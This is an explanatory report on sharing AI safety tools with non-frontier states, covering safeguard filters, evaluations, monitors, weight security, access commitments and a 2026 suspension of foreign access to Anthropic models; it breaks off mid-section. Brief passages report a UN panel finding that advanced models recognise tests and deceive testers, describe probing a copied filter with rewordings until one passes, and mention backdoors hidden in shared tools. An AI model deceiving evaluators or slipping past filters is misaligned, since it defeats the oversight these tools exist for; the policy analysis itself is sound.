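# Giving non-frontier states access to AI safety tools, and whether access commitments can be enforced

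## What AI safety tools are and how they can be transferred

An AI safety tool is anything people use to find, reduce or contain the risks of AI systems, such as a test suite, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a procedure for protecting a model from theft. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and they and their governments also hold most of the safety tools. Other states use these systems and are affected when they fail. By 2026, leaders of several of those states were asking for the means to examine the systems they used. Their request raises the questions of whether the holders ought to share the tools, as a matter of fairness and prudence, and whether anyone can use law or leverage to enforce a supplier's promise to share them.

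Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that most states cannot assess an advanced model and will not be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a host for shared testing across Africa, as KT Press reported in *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026).

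### The kinds of tool

Evaluation software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) scores language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) on accuracy, bias, toxicity and four other measures. However, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the most advanced models can recognise a test and deceive the testers, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. The panel therefore asked for continuous assessment and for methods that show what goes on inside a model.

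Those methods are called interpretability. A simple one is the probe, a small program that reads the numbers passing through a model as it works and estimates, for example, whether the model is treating a statement as false. Monitoring tools track a system's behaviour. For example, a monitor can read each command an AI agent is about to run and halt the agent if the command would wipe a database. A monitor works wherever the operator gives it access to the system's inputs and outputs, but a probe needs access to the model's internal computations, which customers of commercial services do not normally get.

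A safeguard classifier is a second, usually smaller model that labels each request to a language model, or each reply from it, as safe or harmful and blocks the harmful ones. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues built one for eight languages used in Southeast Asia (*SEA-Guard*, 2026). In one example they give, leading filters let through a prompt that assumes every Indonesian is Muslim.

Securing a model's weights means protecting the learned numbers that make up the model from theft. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. Because a large model's weights fill very large files, the limit slows theft and gives staff time to notice it. A country without a frontier company still needs such measures once a ministry runs its own adapted model or a foreign firm opens a data centre there.

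Incident reporting consists mostly of people and agreed forms. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD group of mostly rich economies, said in February 2026 that 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports under the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). He also described a common format for reporting incidents that, according to Digital Watch, could grow into an international response centre. The argument for wide membership is that no single company or country is likely to see enough incidents to spot every pattern.

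The last category is AI models for cyber defence, though people disagree over whether these count as safety tools. Google's Big Sleep found flaws in SQLite, a database engine inside virtually every major operating system, and Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, reportedly found and exploited unknown flaws in every major web browser tested. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers can use the same capabilities. Finding an unknown flaw and writing code to exploit it used to take days, and AI can cut that to minutes. Older models also pose this danger. In December 2025, hackers used an earlier Claude model against Mexican government agencies and took 150 gigabytes of data.

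The dispute arises because tools differ in what they produce. A filter's verdict on a chatbot message is of little use to a criminal, but the location of a software flaw helps whoever acts on it first. Defenders need more time to act because they must write a repair and then install it on every affected machine. A state with few engineers may therefore gain less from a model that finds software flaws than its attackers do. Without the model, though, the state faces attackers who may already have one. Two parties could sign an agreement to share "AI safety tools" in good faith and disagree the next day about whether it covered these models.

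### Who lacks what

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines frontier AI states as countries that host companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 these were chiefly the United States and China, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier. All other countries are non-frontier states, a group that includes countries with very different needs, such as Canada and Sierra Leone.

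Computing power separates frontier states from the rest. Two countries account for roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to a UN panel cited in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a similar total for clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China. Only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI.

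Non-frontier states differ widely in how much they spend on AI safety. Dias compares the 2025 budgets of the government AI safety institutes in Britain (65 million dollars), the EU (51 million) and Canada (36.5 million) with first allocations for trust and safety of about 7 million in Brazil and 2 million in India. These budgets may not cover quite the same work, but the gap between Britain and India is about thirtyfold and would still be large if the coverage differed considerably. India and Brazil are also middle-income countries with large software industries, so poorer states probably have less to spend. Rich allies mostly have people who can test a model, and they want early access to it on terms they can rely on. A low-income country may have neither the testers nor the hardware, in which case access alone would help it little.

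The most quoted figure on the gap compares a number of teams with a number of countries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which handle cyberattacks, and low-income countries have only six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The World Bank, which Gill was citing, made a narrower claim. It wrote that high-income countries host more than 500 such teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association in the field. Other low-income countries may well have teams that are not members.

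Still, the narrower figure describes a real shortage. World Bank experts say only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. In 2022, criminals locked the systems of more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which was not a poor country. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the loss at about 2.4% of annual GDP.

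Computing costs are only part of the difficulty of testing AI. Dias reports that one full run of HELM on 30 models cost $38,001 in fees for the closed models, plus an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. India could pay those fees out of its 2 million, but a university group in a low-income country probably could not. Even a government that can pay for one run needs staff who can choose the tests, repeat them for each new model and interpret the results.

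Economists call this ability to use technology from elsewhere absorptive capacity. It requires staff, computing power, data and institutions. For example, Indian evaluators who used a well-known bias test spent almost all of their effort adapting it. The test uses questions to check whether a model relies on stereotypes about race, gender, religion and other characteristics, but none of the questions cover caste. Before the evaluators could begin their experiment, they had to review the question templates by hand, have people check that each made sense in India, machine-translate them into seven languages, have translators check the results, and devise new measures.

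### From a briefing to a trained team

Suppliers can transfer a tool in several ways, which differ in how much the recipient keeps if the supplier withdraws. A health agency that wants to offer a chatbot to Burmese speakers needs a safeguard filter, and filters made for English will work badly for it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested 20 safeguard models and found that they consistently did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English. Tasawong and colleagues blame the training data. Most multilingual filters learn from machine-translated English examples, but machine translation is poor for many of the region's languages, and the English examples seldom cover local food, history or customs.

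At minimum, a supplier can brief the agency on results. If the agency learns that a filter misses too much in Burmese, it can decline to use it. The agency will need another briefing to learn how the next version performs.

With hosted access, the filter runs on the supplier's computers, and the chatbot sends each message there to be checked. The agency can now block harmful messages and try the filter on its own test cases. But it cannot see how the filter works or retrain it. Its patients' messages also travel abroad, and the supplier can end the service at any time. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful actors could use shared access to pressure weaker ones into adopting policies against their interests. Threatening to end the service is the most obvious way to do this.

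On-site installation puts a copy of the filter on machines in the agency's own building. Messages stay in the country, and the filter keeps running if the connection abroad fails. The agency still needs the supplier for updates whenever users find new ways round the filter, and the supplier may deliver the software in sealed form, with a licence key that expires.

Open release goes further, because nobody can recall a file that others have copied. Tasawong and colleagues announced that they would release everything under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. Their smallest filter has 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), few enough to run on a single good graphics card. Once the agency has the weights, it can run the filter for as long as it likes and retrain it on new Burmese slang. But the filter still reflects its developers' judgement about what counts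 as harmful. Tasawong and colleagues themselves refused to build on existing filters because the safety policies behind them were opaque.

To change that judgement with any confidence, the agency needs the method as well. For SEA-Guard, language models wrote the training examples, and a language model then graded each one ten times, reasoning afresh each time and choosing among five grades from safe (0) to harmful (1) in steps of 0.25. The harm score of an example *x* is its average grade:

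h(x) = Σ s(c) · P(c | x)

Here s(c) is the value of grade *c*, and P(c | x) is the share of the ten readings with that grade. A score above 0.66 makes the example harmful, one below 0.33 makes it safe, and anything between makes it sensitive. If four readings have a value of 0.5, four have 0.75 and two have 1, the score is 0.7, and the filter learns to treat the example as harmful. If the upper threshold were 0.75, the same example would be labelled sensitive. The right threshold depends on what a society will tolerate, but an agency that holds only the finished weights cannot change the threshold used to label the training data.

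Training and joint work leave a state with people who can do all this again, which matters most where the data are worst. Tasawong and colleagues had 32 native speakers check 100 examples each, and the speakers rated 79.5% as high quality and 8.2% as poor in both writing and labels. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the generating model had mixed in Thai and English. An outside supplier would have had trouble noticing this, but a team of Burmese speakers who know the method could find and replace the faulty examples.

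So much local labour may be unnecessary. *CREST* (2025) sorted 100 languages into clusters, trained a filter on just 13 well-resourced ones, and relied on similarities within each cluster to extend the filter to the rest. If that works well enough, one supplier can cover Burmese without any Burmese-speaking engineers. It probably works for a request for help stealing hospital records, which is harmful in any language. It is less promising for an insult that only a local would recognise, because a filter is unlikely to catch a kind of harm that was missing from its training examples.

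Even the lasting forms of transfer have limits. Skilled people emigrate, which Dias lists among the reasons developing countries lack testers. An institution with its own budget and posts retains knowledge better than any individual, which is one reason to set up institutions as well as courses. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists national response teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic among the results of the Bank's cybersecurity work. Open release depends on what companies choose to release next. SEA-Guard is built on open models from Google and China's Alibaba, and the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, by the World Bank's count.

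### What makes a promise of access worth something

A recipient that knows which form of transfer it wants still has to judge how far it can rely on an access commitment. It can mostly do this by answering five questions, which apply to any technology.

1. *Who owes the duty?* A government may sign the treaty while a company owns the filter. Unless a law or a contract binds the company, the recipient holds a promise from a party that cannot perform it.
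2. *How exactly does the text specify it?* "Promote access to safety tools" leaves nearly everything open. "Supply a Burmese filter, with weights and training data, by 1 March" does not.
3. *Who can detect a breach?* Anyone notices when a hosted service goes dark. If the supplier stops updating the Burmese filter, or gives foreign customers a weaker version, only people able to test it will find out, and many recipients have no such people.
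4. *What remedy follows?* It may be money, a court order, the loss of something the supplier values, or nothing. Speed counts too, since damages paid three years later do not protect a hospital under attack this week.
5. *Can the supplier's domestic law override it?* Export controls let a state forbid or license the supply of a technology to foreigners, and many treaties contain a security exception, a clause that frees a state from its obligations where its essential security is at stake. Hosted access and future updates are exposed to both. Weights already delivered are much safer.

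Whether an access commitment can be enforced depends mainly on whether the supplier has promised to try or to deliver. International lawyers call the first an obligation of conduct and the second an obligation of result. Under an obligation of result, the supplier must achieve a stated outcome, such as a filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages in an agreed Burmese test set. If the filter catches 70%, the supplier is in breach, however hard its engineers worked, and a tester with the test set can prove it in an afternoon. Under an obligation of conduct, the supplier must only make reasonable efforts towards the outcome, so the same 70% is weak evidence of a breach. The recipient has to show that the supplier assigned too few people or put other customers first, and the evidence for that is in the supplier's own files.

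Suppliers have legitimate reasons to prefer the weaker duty. Nobody can guarantee the result of research, and some outcomes depend on the recipient. A company that delivers a filter, for example, cannot ensure that a health agency hires someone to maintain it. A drafter can avoid much of this problem by requiring specific acts instead of a final outcome. The agreement could require the supplier to hand over the weights and the labelling procedure by a fixed date, lend two engineers for six months, and publish the Burmese test results every quarter. Each of these is a duty to deliver that does not depend on how well the recipient does its part.

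## The arguments for and against sharing safety tools

Careful drafting of access commitments helps only if suppliers have a reason to make them. Some writers think frontier states owe safety tools to the rest of the world, while others would share them only in return for safety commitments. Critics of sharing fear that the tools will help attackers or rivals. Some people also think non-frontier states should build their own tools and rely less on promises of access.

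The arguments for and against sharing often concern different tools. Someone can consistently support giving away a Burmese-language safeguard filter and restricting access to a model that finds software flaws.

### Sharing as a duty

The people who make decisions about AI mostly live in different countries from the people those decisions may harm. A few companies decide how capable their models become, and a criminal can then use one of those models to attack a hospital in a country that had no say. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the harm to fall hardest on states with few resources to absorb a shock. On this view, frontier states owe safety tools to the countries they put at risk, even if they never meant them any harm.

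The size of the harm is uncertain. Wiaterek and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their GDP, or 4.12 billion dollars, in 2021. The two figures cannot both be right, because Africa's combined GDP was well over 2 trillion dollars, and 4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of that. Costa Rica's losses in 2022 are better evidence that one attack can hurt a whole country. But the attack came before criminals had today's models, so it is evidence of how exposed such states are, not of harm that AI companies caused.

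An objector might add that the criminal does the harm, and that poor countries also benefit from AI, often for free. But people commonly hold a manufacturer responsible for misuse that it could foresee and prevent at little cost, and another copy of a filter costs its owner almost nothing. This reply is weaker for expensive help, such as five years of training for a response team. A general duty of fairness does not determine which state should pay, or how much.

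Frontier states also have a self-interested reason to share. Attackers often take over badly protected computers in one country and use them to reach targets in another, so a weak response team in Kenya is a problem for banks in New York. Dennis and colleagues argue that shared defensive AI could help stop attacks that would otherwise spread across borders. They compare it with satellite tracking data, which the United States gives to other governments, including China's, because satellite collisions harm everyone.

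The argument from self-interest does not depend on conscience, but it covers fewer tools than the argument from fairness. The United States has a selfish reason to help Kenya stop an attack but almost none to help India test a chatbot for caste bias, although fairness is a reason to do both. Yet appeals to fairness have a poor record of raising money. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. A non-frontier state would probably do well to ask first for the tools that also protect the supplier.

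### Sharing as a bargain

A supplier that feels no duty to share may still do so in return for something. The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed such an exchange in 2024. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, the United States would offer an alliance of countries access to AI's benefits if they commit to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk models away from non-members. The precedent is Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

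The exchange addresses a collective action problem. Every state is safer if all of them protect model weights from theft, but each can save money by leaving the protection to others. Suppose a country would save $10 million a year by neglecting security at its data centres, but membership of the alliance is worth $15 million a year to it. The country has a reason to comply as long as it believes it would lose its membership otherwise.

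Non-frontier states differ greatly in what they can offer. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are important to the chip supply chain, and the United States had to coordinate with them on its chip export controls. Sierra Leone has no such leverage. A system of bargains would therefore tend to serve states that already have some power, while the argument from duty favours those with the least.

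Safety tools are also awkward to bargain with. If a supplier cuts off monitoring software to a member that breaks the rules, an already careless state becomes more dangerous, including to the supplier. The member knows this and may doubt that the supplier would carry out the threat. It would make more sense to give every state the basic safety tools and make other benefits, such as cheap chips or early access to commercial models, conditional on following the rules. The strongest cyber-defence models are an exception, because a supplier may have good reason to withhold them from a state that cannot protect them.

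The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has given many states a reason to distrust such bargains. States without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for the sake of global security, and Dennis and colleagues note that their lasting inequality with the nuclear powers has become more contentious over time. A defender of bargains can answer that a conditional offer is still better than none if the conditions really concern safety. Requiring a state to guard a shared model against theft meets that standard, but requiring it to buy cloud services only from the supplier does not. A ban on building competing models is harder to judge, since it could slow a dangerous race or merely protect the supplier's market.

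Some bargains could make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. This is a serious concern if the United States gives chips or training methods to a state near the frontier, but it hardly applies when a state far from the frontier, such as Malawi, receives a test suite.

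### From AI's benefits to safety tools

Most writing on sharing concerns AI's benefits in general, and only part of it applies to safety tools. Dennis and colleagues, who cover sharing in this broader sense, find three motives for it: to help poorer countries grow, to let them control their own technology, and to serve geopolitical aims such as winning support for safety rules.

They also distinguish three things a supplier can share: resources for developing AI (data, computing power and skilled people), access to finished systems, and money. A safeguard filter is a finished system, and a course for testers is a resource. The Windfall Clause is a proposal for sharing money, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. That money could pay testers' salaries, but the companies would not be sharing any tools.

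Dennis and colleagues then list five difficulties, beginning with the possibility that sharing is redundant because markets will spread AI anyway. People in more than 150 countries, for example, have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model hundreds of millions of times. This objection is much weaker for safety tools, because companies sell models wherever people will pay, and few customers will pay for a Burmese filter or a test for caste bias. The faster the models spread, the more such gaps matter. Price is also an obstacle. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, but a filter adds a second model to every request, which raises the bill.

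Sharing may also be intractable, because governments and companies would have to give up things they want. This applies mostly to money and chips. A chip used in Nairobi cannot also be used in Texas, so negotiators must decide who gets how many, and whether to allocate them by country or by population. Software owners can share copies and keep the original. However, skilled testers are scarce in the same way as chips, and recipients still need the other things a tool depends on, such as internet access. About a third of the world's people lack reliable access, so a hosted filter is useless to them.

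Sharing AI could add risk in two ways. Criminals or hostile states may misuse what they receive, and a larger number of frontier developers may compete by cutting back on safety tests. A test suite will not turn Kenya into a frontier developer, so the competition risk applies to sharing chips and training methods and hardly at all to sharing safety tools. Misuse is a real danger with some safety tools. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, so geopolitics will restrict access to cyber-defence models far more than access to incident forms.

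The risk of coercion applies fully to safety tools. A frontier state can restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. It can also threaten to end a hosted service. Losing the software that monitors its hospital networks would leave a country exposed immediately, while losing an AI tutoring service would make its schools worse. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 made such a loss easier to imagine.

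*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", so a transfer that spread dangerous capabilities would not count as proper benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any effort to widen international access, whatever the motive, and treat danger as one of the difficulties such an effort may run into.

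The Oxford arrangement suits safety tools well because many of them fall under two of its pillars. A supplier that trains the staff of a Kenyan data centre to protect model weights transfers technology and also helps protect dangerous models from theft. With a model that finds software flaws, though, the same two pillars conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

### Which tools could help a rival or an attacker

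One argument for restricting sharing is that a supplier can release a withheld tool later but cannot take back one it has released. Some tools also reveal what the supplier's models can do, and thieves may steal them from a recipient with weak security. The American government has applied similar reasoning to chips, whose export it controls with help from Japan and the Netherlands. But delay can also do permanent damage, because if thieves publish patients' records while a country waits for a tool, those patients cannot get their privacy back.

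Whether the fears are justified depends on the tool. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses each area of work by whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. Because the paper focuses on rivals such as the United States and China, its test is stricter than most non-frontier states require. Ghana will not soon overtake an American AI company, so a gain for Ghana matters to the United States mainly if the tool then leaks to someone else. Even rivals have sometimes shared safety tools. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for nuclear weapon locks, which were simple enough to explain without compromising weapon secrets.

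Shared procedures, such as a common form for reporting incidents, do well on this test because they mostly contain what all parties already know. Completed reports need more care, since a description of an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues also favour work on verification, meaning methods for checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. An inspector who only confirms a figure the company has declared learns little else, although visiting a data centre could reveal its security arrangements.

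Suppliers can share standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret. Countries already do this with encryption, agreeing on international requirements for cryptographic equipment while each builds and guards its own. A supplier that showed a foreign partner exactly how it protects its servers would also reveal their weak points.

Evaluation is a harder case because the software and the tests carry different risks. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are programs for running evaluations, and Bucknall and colleagues think high-level frameworks of this kind probably expose nothing sensitive. Tests for bias or false statements are also fairly harmless. But a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain sensitive knowledge about weapons, and it gives anyone who wants such a model a score to improve.

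The techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also be sensitive. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A supplier could therefore give away the software and the harmless tests, and run the dangerous tests itself for the recipient.

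An interpretability probe is of little use to an attacker, but an outsider can use one only if the model's owner releases the weights or runs the probe for them. The disagreement is therefore about access to the model.

Filters and monitors do little to make anyone's AI more capable. But someone with a copy of a filter can privately try thousands of rewordings of a blocked message until one gets through. A recipient can reduce this danger by retraining its own copy, because a message that fools the published version may not fool the altered one. Recipients also face risks from suppliers. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed tool, and they suggest developing tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws. If a ministry installs a foreign monitor that it cannot inspect, and the monitor has access to every command the ministry's AI agents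 run, the supplier would be well placed to spy on the ministry.

### Choosing which defenders get the strongest models

Cyber-defence models fail the test most clearly, because attackers can use them too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three levels of "differential access", which means shaping who can use such systems so that defenders gain more than attackers.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
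|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Anyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders | Criminals can use them too |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Vetting is slow and can favour well-resourced organisations |
| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a small gang attack like a state | A select few | Other defenders are unprepared if attackers get something similar |

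A developer first scores the model in each area of cyber skill on a scale from 0, for no ability, to 6, for the ability of a well-resourced state. The highest score becomes the model's overall score, so a model that scores 2 at detecting intruders and 5 at exploiting flaws counts as a 5. The developer then considers how securely each defender can use the model and how many other people depend on that defender.

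This method may not favour the states that most need help. In the example tiers, the makers of major operating systems and security products get nearly unrestricted use, smaller security firms and independent researchers get partial use, and everyone else gets a version with full safeguards. A ministry in Malawi might well end up in the lowest tier, because thieves could steal its login details and use the model themselves. Placing it there would be sensible, but states with the weakest defences would then get the least help. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that tiers can widen such gaps.

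Its main remedy is to favour defenders whose work protects others. If Microsoft uses a model to repair Windows, Malawi benefits as soon as it installs the update, but not if the flaw is in software that a local firm wrote for its tax office. *Asymmetry by Design* describes another scheme that could cover this case, in which the operator keeps the model, attacks a client's systems with permission and reports what it finds. But a foreign operator would then know how to break into Malawi's tax office, so Malawi would have to trust it a good deal.

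A less powerful tool may often be the better choice. National response teams spend much of their time finding and dealing with intruders, so they would gain more from a model that detects attacks than from one that finds unknown flaws. A detection model is also less useful to criminals. It is probably the best place to start for a low-income country with a small team.

The argument against tight restriction is that attackers may get similar capabilities anyway. They can use open models slightly behind the frontier or steal an advanced model, and a strong intelligence service can develop its own. If defenders have nothing comparable when that happens, the result is what *Asymmetry by Design* calls an "offensive overhang". A restriction therefore mostly delays attackers, and its value depends on how many flaws the selected defenders fix during the delay.

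In June 2025, *Asymmetry by Design* said that Promote Access probably suited much of the AI then in use. The case for Promote Access is weaker for models as capable as Claude Mythos, which belong much closer to Deny by Default on the paper's scale.

### Whether safer technology invites more risk

Even a tool that doesn't help attackers might fail to make AI safer. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe examined this possibility in an August 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model. The model assumes that a company can build a more capable system by accepting more risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) expresses this trade-off between safety and performance as a number, θ. If θ is 0.5, a 10% rise in performance makes the system about 5% less safe unless the company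 spends more on safety.

A breakthrough in safety research lowers the risk of AI systems at every level of performance. Companies can keep their current systems and gain the extra safety, or they can build more capable systems and give up the extra safety. Economists call the second response risk compensation. For example, cyclists who wear helmets may ride a little faster, but they usually remain safer overall. Companies in a race have a stronger reason to give up their safety gains, because a cautious company may lose to a rival.

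For example, two companies might compete for a prize of $100 million, with only the winner deploying its system. If the system causes a disaster, the winner gets nothing. Each company can build a cautious system, with a 5% chance of disaster, or a fast one, with a 20% chance. Each wins half the time if both build the same kind, but a fast system beats a cautious one 55% of the time.

If both companies build cautious systems, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 million dollars. A company that switched to the fast system could expect 0.55 × 0.80 × 100 = 44 million. Against a fast rival, a company can expect 42.75 million with a cautious system and 40 million with a fast one. Both companies therefore build cautious systems, and the risk of disaster is 5%.

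Now a researcher publishes a technique that cuts both risks to a quarter, so that the cautious system has a 1.25% chance of disaster and the fast one 5%. If both stay cautious, each can expect about 49.4 million. A company that switches can expect 0.55 × 0.95 × 100 = 52.25 million. Both switch, and the risk of disaster is 5% again. The result changes with the size of the breakthrough:

| Published technique | Risk of cautious system | Risk of fast system | Companies build | Risk of disaster |
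|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | Cautious | 5% |
| Cuts risks to a half | 2.5% | 10% | Fast | 10% |
| Cuts risks to a quarter | 1.25% | 5% | Fast | 5% |
| Cuts risks to a tenth | 0.5% | 2% | Fast | 2% |

A modest improvement doubles the risk here, partly because the companies have only two designs to choose from. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. The gain in the last row is more typical of the model. Companies eventually find further performance too expensive, and any safety improvement beyond that point reduces the risk.

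Companies that cared little about safety to begin with may already be at that point, so safety research may help most with them. If the fast system in the example won 65% of the time, both companies would build it even before the breakthrough, with a 20% risk of disaster. The breakthrough would then cut that risk to a quarter, or 5%.

These results come from theory, and nobody has measured the effect among AI companies. Newer theoretical models give the worry some support. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can keep racing forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. They also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This is a reason to share evaluations, which help reveal capabilities.

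A comment on the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* makes the similar point that the company that presses ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and that much safety work gives companies a common picture of how high the risk is.

The racing effect would not apply to a state that develops no frontier models and receives tools only for the systems it uses. If a bank in Kigali installs a monitor for its AI system, American companies still face the same choice between cautious and fast systems. The effect could apply if the state began developing frontier models, as the United Arab Emirates has tried to do, or if frontier companies adopted methods from joint research.

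Ordinary risk compensation is still possible. A hospital with a good filter might let its chatbot advise on drug doses, a use it would not have risked before. This is closer to the cyclist's case, so the filter would probably still do some good. A health regulator can also forbid the riskier use until tests show the filter is good enough for it.

### Building tools at home

Some of the strongest doubts about sharing come from people who want its recipients to gain more. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that what suppliers call sharing may leave recipients dependent on them. They expect rivalry between the United States and China to shape the terms, so that choosing a supplier also means choosing a side. Foreign aid creates the same pressure, but a government that dislikes one donor's conditions has more alternatives than it does with advanced AI, which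 few countries other than these two can supply.

A broken promise of access can leave a country worse off than no promise at all. A health ministry that expects a foreign company to supply its filter for ten years has little reason to train engineers who could build one. Dennis and colleagues point out that if the company suddenly withdrew, the country could be more vulnerable than it was at the start. They also cite work by Abeba Birhane and Marie-Therese Png on how poorer countries come to depend on technology that richer ones control.

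Tools built abroad may also fit the needs of the country that made them better than local needs. The well-known bias test that has no questions about caste is one example. Wiaterek and colleagues offer a looser parallel, the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They link such failures to neglect of local conditions, such as a shortage of engineers. But politics also played a large part at Bataan, where a new government abandoned the plant in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster.

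The obvious objection to building at home is the cost. A small country may also wait years for a capable team while criminals are already attacking it. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that non-frontier states work out what bargaining power they have and coordinate their demands. They single out India, which they describe as the largest open market for big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. India could ask for access to frontier models and the means to develop its own. But few other countries could make that demand alone, and India may not want the same things as Malawi.

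A tool can suit a country without being developed entirely there. Wiaterek and colleagues credit the security of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, with helping to win users' trust. The British company Vodafone developed M-PESA with its Kenyan partner, Safaricom. A similar division of labour could work for AI safety. The software that runs a test is much the same everywhere, so a country can import it and have its own people write the questions and decide what counts as harmful.

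States with skilled evaluators still need access to the models. An evaluator in Kigali may be as good as any in London, but she cannot test a closed model unless its owner gives her access. Once she has it, she can check whether the owner is complying with the agreement.

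## The 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the United States Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest AI models. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most users did not regain access until 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic described one of the two models as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. The company had only just begun inviting organisations in allied countries to use models of this kind.

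### How organisations got into Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, most of them American, access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The members used the model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because attackers could use it too, which made Glasswing a large practical trial of differential access.

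Business Standard reported that foreign banks, regulators and governments soon asked for the model, or at least for briefings on the flaws. They had reason to hurry, since Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

Political contacts may have helped some applicants get access. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks received access in May after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Anthropic had turned down EU regulators, and it also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It cited short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

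After meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic changed its position and offered ENISA access, but the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not use the model yet, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was inviting about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which would have to meet its security requirements first. It did not name the countries. The Financial Times, whose report Business Standard relayed, named 14 from its own sources:

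- Australia, Canada and New Zealand
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- India, Japan and South Korea

NATO and ENISA were also on the list. The 14 listed countries become 16 if Anthropic was also counting the United States and Britain, so the list may be complete or close to it. It includes no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia, and India is the only listed country that is not rich.

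### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had heavy safeguards. For example, Anthropic's software passed users' cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

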